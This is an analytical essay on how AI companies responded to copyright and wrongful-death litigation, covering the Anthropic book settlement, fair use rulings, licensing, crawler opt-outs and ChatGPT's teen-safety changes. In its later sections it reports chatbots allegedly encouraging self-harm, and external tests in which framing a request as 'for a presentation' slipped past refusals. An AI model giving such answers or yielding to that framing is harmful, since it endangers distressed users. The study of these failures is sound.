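In July the judge let the writers sue Anthropic on behalf of other copyright owners. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review that decision, and the parties agreed on a settlement in August while the request was pending. At $150,000 per book, damages for the books in the final settlement could have reached $72.4 billion, more than the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued the whole company in March.

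Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the fund at $1.5 billion for 482,460 books. To qualify, a book had to be among those Anthropic downloaded from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror, have an ISBN or an ASIN (Amazon's product number), and have a timely US copyright registration. The table compares the payment with the range of statutory damages and with Anthropic's market value, which the Associated Press reported as about $1.75 trillion after the company's first day of trading in November 2026.

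| | Per book | All 482,460 books | Share of Anthropic's later market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million | 0.02% |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion | 0.09% |
| Maximum if not wilful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 0.8% |
| Maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 4.1% |

The settlement was therefore about 2% of the maximum. Legal fees and expenses reduce the payment to about $2,855 per book, which authors and publishers generally share. Some authors objected that this was too little. Martínez-Olguín replied that they might have lost at trial, and that an enormous award might not have been upheld on appeal.

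The market value is a poor measure of the settlement's burden on Anthropic in 2025, when the company's annual revenue was just over $1 billion, according to Alsup's order. It is a better measure of what the company gained by moving quickly. If early access to books added even a tenth of one percent to Anthropic's eventual value, that gain covered the cost of the settlement. Nobody has measured that contribution, but a competitor looking only at the amounts could still conclude that it is worth copying books first and paying later.

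The eligibility rules also made the settlement cheaper. Many of the ineligible copies were duplicates or had no timely US registration. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies in total, so the settlement averages about $214 per copy.

Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two shadow libraries and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. It does not have to delete any model, and it told the court that it had not trained any commercially released model on either library. Owners of the books on the settlement's list gave up their claims over past copying and training, but they can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onward. Owners of books not on the list keep all their claims.

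AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four settlement payments, the last due in September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed the settlement's approval. The case ended without setting a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, so Alsup's distinction between training and piracy remains one trial judge's view.

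### Where other courts disagree

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). He agreed that training was transformative but gave more weight to market harm. He thought large numbers of cheap AI-written books could reduce demand for books written by humans, which would often make training unlawful. Meta won because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of such harm. Alsup had rejected the same theory, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write.

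Chhabria was more lenient about piracy. He did not treat downloading as a separate use, because Meta's ultimate purpose was training, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models Is Fair Use* (2025). He left open whether Meta is liable for uploading pirated books to other people. In December 2025 the authors suing Meta asked to add a claim that it had contributed to other users' infringement, Law360 reported. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, Chhabria allowed them to add it, and the uploading claims are expected to reach summary judgment in early 2027.

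The first appeals court decision went against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for legal research and was not a frontier developer. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train the search engine, with questions based on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in its Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this use of the headnotes was not fair use.

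In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used Westlaw's headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to replace it. ROSS's tool was not generative and only returned passages from existing opinions. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues on behalf of copyright owners that the court's reasoning applies more broadly. Lawyers expect plaintiffs to test that argument soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where most frontier developers are defending their cases.

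Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS had closed by early 2021. The trial judge sent the fair use question to a jury in 2023, then changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters in 2025. Because ROSS had already closed, the ruling was more useful to other companies than to ROSS.

The next major decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Stein now has about a dozen similar cases. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the basic question as still unsettled.

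A 2019 EU directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out. European courts have disagreed about whether trained models contain unlawful copies of the works used to train them. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable because its models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated this as unlawful copying that the directive's exception did not cover. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image model did not contain infringing copies of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had dropped its claim over the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can therefore reduce some legal risk by choosing where to train, without changing what it copies.

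### Buying and scanning books

Anthropic switched to buying books before any court had ruled on AI training. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He emailed major publishers about licences that spring but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and hired contractors to cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

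The authors did not sue until August, so their suit can't explain the change. But other writers had sued OpenAI and Meta in the summer of 2023, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics that October. Anthropic also had far more money by then. Amazon had promised to invest up to $4 billion.

Fear of liability probably still mattered. Anthropic bought print copies of books it already had as pirated files, including books by all three writers who later sued. It may have bought some books to get better scans or missing titles, but it had less reason to buy text it already had unless it valued having a lawful copy. Buying and scanning books also resembled what an appeals court had allowed in 2015, when Google won a case over scanning library books.

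The change reduced Anthropic's legal risk but did little for writers, who earn nothing when someone buys a used book. It was also incomplete, because the company kept the pirated files. A cautious company would have deleted them in 2024, though deleting evidence after a lawsuit becomes likely creates another legal problem.

Alsup's ruling made buying and scanning books more attractive than licensing them. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, that paid $5,000 per book for three years of training use, split equally between author and publisher. At that price, licensing the 482,460 books in the settlement would have cost $2.4 billion, compared with less than $10 million to buy and scan them at an assumed $20 each.

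### Licensing and Gibson's feedback argument

Licensing deals have nevertheless become common, especially for news. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press in July 2023 and with the German publisher Axel Springer that December. The Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years from a May 2024 deal with OpenAI. It also reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year under a May 2025 deal. Starting in October 2025, the large record companies signed several deals with AI music firms.

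Some of these deals resulted from lawsuits. Universal Music licensed its catalogue to the AI music company Udio as part of a settlement in October 2025. The link to litigation is weaker for the Associated Press, which signed with OpenAI about two weeks after the first authors' suit against the company and had probably been negotiating for longer. The New York Times sued OpenAI only after talks between them had failed. Developers kept signing deals after two judges ruled in June 2025 that training was or could be fair use, which suggests that legal risk was not their only motive. Part of the reason is that a licence can also provide current news, archives behind paywalls and permission to show articles to users.

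*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007), by the law professor James Gibson, describes how cautious licensing can expand copyright even if nobody lobbies for it or wins a landmark case. Fair use is vague and losing a lawsuit is expensive, so a cautious company buys a licence it may not need. As others do the same, a market for such licences develops. A copyright owner can then argue in court that unlicensed copying deprives her of licence fees, which counts against fair use. Fair use narrows, more companies buy licences, and the process repeats.

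Suppose a licence costs $20 million, and a company that copies without one has a 15% chance of losing $100 million in court. A risk-neutral company expects to lose $15 million by copying, so it does not buy the licence. A cautious company buys it anyway. If enough companies buy licences and the chance of losing rises to 25%, the expected loss becomes $25 million, and the risk-neutral company buys one too.

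Courts disagree on whether a copyright owner's lost licensing fees count against fair use. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a New York appeals court counted the fees lost when Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a system through which companies could pay. The trial judge in the ROSS case went further. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), he found the effect on "a potential market for AI training data" sufficient, whether or not anyone had yet sold such data. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs Is Fair Use* reports that Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. Their approach avoids a circular argument, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair.

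Judge Stein must follow *Texaco*. In a brief filed with him in October, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that "robust" markets for training licences exist. Its evidence includes OpenAI's own agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer. Meta's engineering director had feared that licences would be used against a developer in this way. In *Kadrey*, Meta (2025) had argued that no market for licensing the authors' books for training existed or was likely to form.

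The companies in Gibson's account don't consider how their licences affect the law. A developer that does has a reason to take the risk of using works without a licence. If a $1 million licence raised its chance of losing a $10 billion claim by one percentage point, the licence's expected cost would be $101 million. But one company's refusal achieves little when its rivals are already creating a market for licences. Meta signed a news deal with Reuters in October 2024, while *Kadrey* was pending, so concern about the legal effect of licences did not stop it from signing any. Licences to show current news are also easier to distinguish from a licence to train on novels.

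### Publishers' opt-outs

Website owners can ask automated programs not to copy their pages by listing those programs in a file called robots.txt. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that publishers could block its training crawler this way. Google followed in September with a setting called Google-Extended. The Reuters Institute found that by the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% blocked Google's. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that the most important sources in a common training dataset had fully restricted more than a quarter of their text within about a year.

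OpenAI announced its opt-out within two months of the first lawsuits by authors against it. EU countries were due to recognise opt-outs in their laws by June 2021, so the statute alone had not prompted developers to offer one. Bad publicity and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act may also have contributed. Developers gave up little data by honouring opt-outs, which apply only to a crawler's future visits. They could keep what they had already collected, and copies of a blocked article often remain available on other websites.

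EU law now gives developers a stronger reason to respect opt-outs. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for doing so. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to follow robots.txt and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the part on safety and security.

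American law protects opt-outs less. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had illegally bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt, which he compared to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Reddit has sued Anthropic, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers visited its site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputes the claim. TollBit, which sells tools for charging AI crawlers and so profits from publishers' concern about them, reported that the share of AI bot visits that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to 13.3% in the second quarter of 2025. Its figures include bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question as well as those that collect training data.

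### Later piracy claims

Plaintiffs kept filing piracy suits after the *Bartz* ruling. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity over books from shadow libraries. Music publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026, alleging that it had pirated more than 20,000 songs and seeking over $3 billion. AI Law Wiki counts more than 80 pending copyright suits against AI companies.

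Much of the conduct in the music publishers' suit came to light through *Bartz*. It dates mainly from 2021 and 2022, so it doesn't show that developers still pirated books after Alsup's ruling in June 2025. Meta's downloads in 2024 also predate the ruling, but they are better evidence of continued risk-taking because the company was already defending a suit over pirated books. No public record shows a frontier developer downloading from a shadow library after June 2025, but such conduct usually comes to light in court files only years later.

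### Disclosure of training data

Developers now reveal less about their training data than they did before the lawsuits. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed its main datasets and the share of each. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld this information, citing competition and safety. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, published in February 2023, named Books3 as a source, and the writers who sued Meta in July used that statement in their complaint. Eleven days after they sued, Meta's paper on Llama 2 mentioned only "a new mix of publicly available online data".

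Meta had presumably written most of the Llama 2 paper before the authors sued, so their suit is unlikely to have caused the change. But other copyright owners had already sued AI companies by then, and naming a pirated dataset was clearly a legal risk. OpenAI's stated reason, competition, is also plausible, since a rival could copy a good mix of data. The timing doesn't show how much litigation and competition each contributed to the secrecy.

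The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the December 2025 edition. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stricter criteria account for part of the fall, and the index measures many things unrelated to copyright.

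Laws have begun to require some disclosure about training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train models released since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. California's Training Data Transparency Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to describe their datasets in general terms, including whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued to block the California law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Neither law requires a list of every work, so an author may still be unable to find out whether a developer used her book.

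Secrecy can also hurt a developer in court, because a defendant has to prove fair use. Anthropic resisted saying which pirated books it had copied and for what purposes. Judge Alsup held the missing evidence against the company and refused to approve copies made from its library for uses other than training.

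## What developers changed in products that people use

The copyright suits made developers' internal messages public, but the injury suits have not yet done so. Changes to the products are better documented. Companies usually announce new safeguards and features, so outsiders can compare their timing with events in court.

| Date | Suits, rulings and political events | Restrictions | Expansions |
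|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Character.AI limits sexual chats with minors | |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | | Google tells parents it will open Gemini to children under 13 |
| June to August 2025 | | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks | Character.AI adds video tools and a social feed; xAI launches companions; OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent |
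| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | OpenAI publishes plans to protect distressed users | |
| September 2025 | Bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces age prediction | |
| October 2025 | California enacts its companion chatbot law | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model; Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | OpenAI announces erotica for verified adults |
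| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Character.AI's ban takes effect | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1, with a warmer style |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI and Google settle | xAI restricts edits to photos of real people; Meta suspends AI characters for teenagers; OpenAI begins age prediction | OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health |
| February 2026 | Tumbler Ridge shooting; Canadian ministers threaten legislation | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT and describes broader criteria for telling the police about threats | |
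| March 2026 | | OpenAI shelves its plan for erotica | |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI describes safety notes that carry over between ChatGPT conversations | |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | | |

### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for teenagers

Character.AI introduced its first limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It could hardly have designed them in a day, so it probably prepared them earlier, perhaps because it knew a lawsuit or news story was coming.

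A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit open-ended chats for users under 18 to two hours a day, then end them by 25 November, and would introduce a new age-checking system. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the restriction as in force since 25 November.

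This ban is the clearest case in the timeline of a company reducing its activity level instead of only adding precautions. It probably cost Character.AI less than it appears, because under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, according to the company. The ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how it would do so.

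Character.AI attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators, according to K-12 Dive, and did not mention the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence about its motives, because a defendant's lawyers would advise against presenting a safety change as a response to a suit. The company settled with Garcia and other families ten weeks later. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* quotes a joint statement in which the plaintiffs' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety. No public document shows that the settlement required the ban, but the ban may have made it easier to settle.

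### What the Raines allege about GPT-4o

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing on GPT-4o to one week to launch before Google. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

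The Raines attribute the one-week figure to "reports". OpenAI employees had told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the process was rushed, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Another family repeats the allegation in *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The second complaint adds little evidence if both rely on the same reports, and no court has tested the claim.

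Even if the claim is true, more testing time might not have exposed the flaw that the Raines blame for their son's death. The employees' accounts mostly concern the team that tests for catastrophic risks, not the staff who work on harm to distressed users. The Raines also point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5% when the company later tested it in longer conversations. Another month of single-question tests would probably not have revealed the problem.

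The Raines' other main allegation concerns changes to ChatGPT's written rules on self-harm. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told the chatbot to refuse requests for content that promoted or depicted self-harm. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI published new rules, under which the chatbot should let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care. The wording of these documents is public. The Raines allege that OpenAI made the changes to increase engagement and that the changes contributed to Adam's death.

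OpenAI made the February change four months after Garcia sued Character.AI over a similar death. The rules still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, so the change was not simply a relaxation. But this first suit against another chatbot company evidently did not lead OpenAI to adopt the most legally cautious rule available.

OpenAI was stricter about copyright than about self-harm. According to the Raines, ChatGPT refused to reproduce song lyrics or a copyrighted book, but when OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, it never ended a conversation. Authors and publishers had been suing OpenAI over copying since 2023, but nobody had sued it over a suicide before August 2025. This fits the idea that developers guard most against the legal claims they already face. There is also an innocent explanation, because refusing to talk to a suicidal person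 may harm them, whereas refusing to print a song does users little harm.

### How OpenAI responded to the suit

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The company admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it announced plans for parental controls and for connecting users with trusted contacts. It wrote that it had meant to share more after its next major update, but that recent "heartbreaking cases" made it important to do so sooner. A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it said the work was already under way and set out a 120-day programme. It also promised to send conversations showing acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which had followed safety rules more consistently in its tests.

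OpenAI launched parental controls at the end of September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, turn off features such as memory, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and be notified if the system detects acute distress. The company said that earlier in 2025 it had started building ways for families to use ChatGPT together. That is plausible, because the five weeks between the suit and the launch were a short time to design and release such a system. The suit may still have brought the launch forward.

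When the Raines sued OpenAI, they asked for three changes (Los Angeles Times, 2025). OpenAI adopted weaker versions of two and rejected the third.

| What the Raines asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Estimated ages from behaviour, and asked for proof only from adults whom the system treated as minors |
| Parental consent and parental controls | Offered optional controls, without requiring a parent's consent |
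| An automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm | Kept the conversation open, with better training and referrals to crisis services |

The Raines call these measures cosmetic because parents have to find the controls and switch them on. They also claim the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which conflicts with OpenAI's description of its distress notifications. Both accounts could be partly right if the system misses some conversations.

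OpenAI chose not to end conversations at the first mention of suicide, which shows that it was not simply minimising its legal exposure. Ending them would give a plaintiff much less to quote, but it would also abandon a person in crisis. The company says it developed its approach with psychiatrists and other doctors. The Raines attribute the decision not to end conversations to a wish to keep users engaged.

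Age prediction also has commercial uses. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI presented it as protection for teenagers and said it would treat users as minors when unsure of their age. OpenAI introduced the system in January 2026 and added, in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), that it would let the company "treat adults like adults". Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT and would not show them to users it believed were under 18.

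Some of the safeguards went further than OpenAI wanted. In October 2025 Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many people who had no such problems. He said in the same post that OpenAI would relax most of the restrictions. Calfee and Craswell's model predicts such overcaution when a company can identify a precaution that courts are likely to care about.

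### GPT-4o's withdrawal

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Raines sued. It then restored the model for paying users who missed its style. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o, the model named in the suits, for more than five months after the first suit, and withdrew it again on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI (2026) gave a commercial reason for withdrawing GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. According to The Decoder, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. The Decoder also quotes Altman as saying earlier that the model "was causing some users harm", though he promised at the time to keep it available to paying adults. The lawsuits may have helped change his mind, but a company mainly afraid of liability would have acted sooner. OpenAI also kept the model available to outside software developers at that point,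 so the withdrawal reduced its legal exposure only in its own app.

### When to tell the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat to other people, but not about users who threatened to harm only themselves, because it wanted to protect their privacy. Three weeks later it made a partial exception for teenagers in acute distress whose parents it could not reach.

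The Tumbler Ridge shooting tested the rule on threats to others. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because it had seen no sign of a credible and imminent plan. On 25 February 2026, Osman reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* that Canadian ministers were threatening to legislate unless the company changed its practices.

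The next day Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that OpenAI no longer required a user to reveal a target, a method and a time before it would consider contacting the police (O'Leary, 2026). She said the company would report the 2025 account if it found the account today. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police and, because the attacker had opened a second account, better detection of banned users who return.

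The letter dates the new criteria to some months before the shooting became a public controversy, but Global News reported that OpenAI would not say exactly when it had adopted them. If O'Leary's account is right, the ministers won further commitments but did not cause the original change. The families' suits in April came too late to cause the original change or the further commitments.

Those families can also quote O'Leary's statement about the 2025 account, which suggests that the old criteria were too narrow. OpenAI accepted that risk to satisfy a government that was threatening to act within weeks. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has begun to monitor users less to avoid learning about threats, as the economic model implies it might, but outsiders would have trouble detecting that.

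### What companies launched while the suits were pending

Developers kept expanding into new and sensitive uses despite the lawsuits. Google was a defendant in the Garcia case when it prepared to offer Gemini to young children with a parent's permission. Character.AI launched a video generator, interactive stories and a social feed in the summer after Judge Conway's ruling, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. On 7 January 2026, the day a court filing disclosed Character.AI's settlement with Garcia, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records.

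OpenAI also kept features that plaintiffs criticise. Its memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, was on by default when it launched in 2024. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that memory draws users deeper into conversation, and criticises how OpenAI promoted its agent, its health advice and its safety for teenagers. The state opens the complaint by citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls and replying "Not so." A company that advertises a safeguard can therefore face a new legal risk if the safeguard fails. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which may be good for parents who would otherwise rely on the promise.

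Adult content is the main product that OpenAI announced and then abandoned. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. After criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026.

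The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons for the decision. Models trained to produce explicit material also produced scenes of illegal acts. Age prediction was wrong about 10% of the time. Advisers feared that sexual conversations would make vulnerable users dependent, and some investors thought the feature risked OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". Pending lawsuits over deaths made the advisers' warning more serious, but none of the reported objections was directly about damages.

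These decisions resemble those of medical device makers, which Galasso and Luo found held back new products of the kind at issue in a lawsuit but not other kinds. OpenAI shelved a feature that could deepen emotional attachment but continued its work on agents and health. It also expected to earn little from the shelved feature, as DuPont did from its implant plastics.

### Safer in general, or only on the harms in the complaints?

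OpenAI's own tests suggest that ChatGPT improved most on the harms that plaintiffs had named. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with the one from 15 August. The table converts some of the addendum's scores into failure rates, the share of answers that broke OpenAI's rules on deliberately difficult tests.

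| Test | August version | October version | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −95% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | −90% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | −58% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | −47% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 19.5% | 11.0% | −44% |
| Violent crime | 21.8% | 16.6% | −24% |
| Threatening hate speech | 22.0% | 20.9% | −5% |
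| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +12% |

The two largest improvements exaggerate the difference between the old and new versions. OpenAI built both tests that autumn around cases its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score poorly. OpenAI also wrote the rules, trained the new version to follow them and graded the answers with its own software. The new version improved on crime too, though by less, so some of the benefit spread beyond mental health.

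Doctors and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers for OpenAI found a smaller improvement. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Across the topics they reviewed, the experts agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

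OpenAI also estimated that the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide in real conversations had fallen by 65%. A safer product could still cause more harm in total if many more people used it. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If conversations about suicide grew in proportion to users and OpenAI's estimate held, the total number of unsatisfactory answers would still have fallen by about 55%.

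The next major safeguard also targeted the harms in the lawsuits. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described short notes that let ChatGPT remember warning signs from one conversation to the next. In its tests on the default model, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for threats to others. OpenAI said it might later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. Misuse in those two areas could injure the most people, but no victim has yet sued over it.

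### What outside testers found

Outside tests show less consistent progress. Before the Raines sued, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) rated more than half of 1,200 answers harmful. Futurism reported that the group also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 120 prompts, and rated 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and CCDH tested GPT-5 as OpenAI launched it in August, before the October update.

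In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested later models with CCDH's prompts. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer. The middle column shows the results when the researchers added that the request was "for a presentation", an easy way to get round a refusal.

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Same prompts, "for a presentation" | Eating disorders |
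|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 23% | 54% |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 11% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | 13% | 58% | 38% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, while the number of lawsuits against it was growing. Both models did worse on the test than GPT-5. OpenAI says feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth shaped both models. Friendlier models may also be more willing to answer dangerous questions, but the test can't show that this caused the worse results.

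The comparison has two limits. Stamatis and colleagues tested the models directly, without the extra filters, age checks and rerouting in the ChatGPT app. Four of the six authors, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which sells a rival mental health chatbot that scored better overall. But they reported results that did not favour Slingshot's product, including two older tests on which every model scored close to 100%.

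Longer conversations give a better picture of ChatGPT. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. On a ten-point scale, scores for recognizing a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. In a conversation with a minor who self-harmed, GPT-4o scored as low as 3.6 in the early stages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Scores for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28, mostly because GPT-5-mini gave more advice that should come from a professional. The researchers scored the answers with their own automated tool, and clinicians might have judged them differently.

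The test seems to show progress on the failure at the centre of the lawsuits and slightly worse performance elsewhere. All of the improvement came before the Raines sued, since OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5-mini in early August. The company could have been reacting to Garcia's suit against Character.AI or fixing a known problem for its own reasons.

Companion apps remain riskier than general chatbots. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated users moving from thoughts of suicide towards a plan, and counted 15.1 warning signs per trial in companion apps, compared with 5.0 in general chatbots. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* found that only 9 of 25 chatbots verified users' ages. All 10 general assistants had a policy on self-harm content, but only 7 of the 15 companions did. Teenagers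 who leave Character.AI because of its ban can find alternatives with weaker safeguards.

Many products still miss suicidal intent when users express it indirectly. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, researchers posed as a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". Three of ten therapy and companion bots missed the meaning and supported her wish, although all ten responded to explicit talk of suicide. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with his chatbot, in which it urged him to "come home", was similarly indirect. A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, finds that newer chatbots handle direct statements from simulated teenagers much better than older ones but can still miss or mishandle the risk. This pattern could arise because companies fix the cases that are easiest to recognise in a complaint, or because they start with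 the cases that are easiest to fix.

### Other explanations for the changes

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, is one rival explanation for these changes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is, and must publish their protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027 they must report annually how often they refer users to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

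Character.AI's ban on under-18s and OpenAI's age prediction went beyond California's law, which does not require parental controls, age checks or a ban on minors. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors away from many companion chatbots. Several of the law's duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so a company concerned only with this law would have had a reason not to check users' ages.

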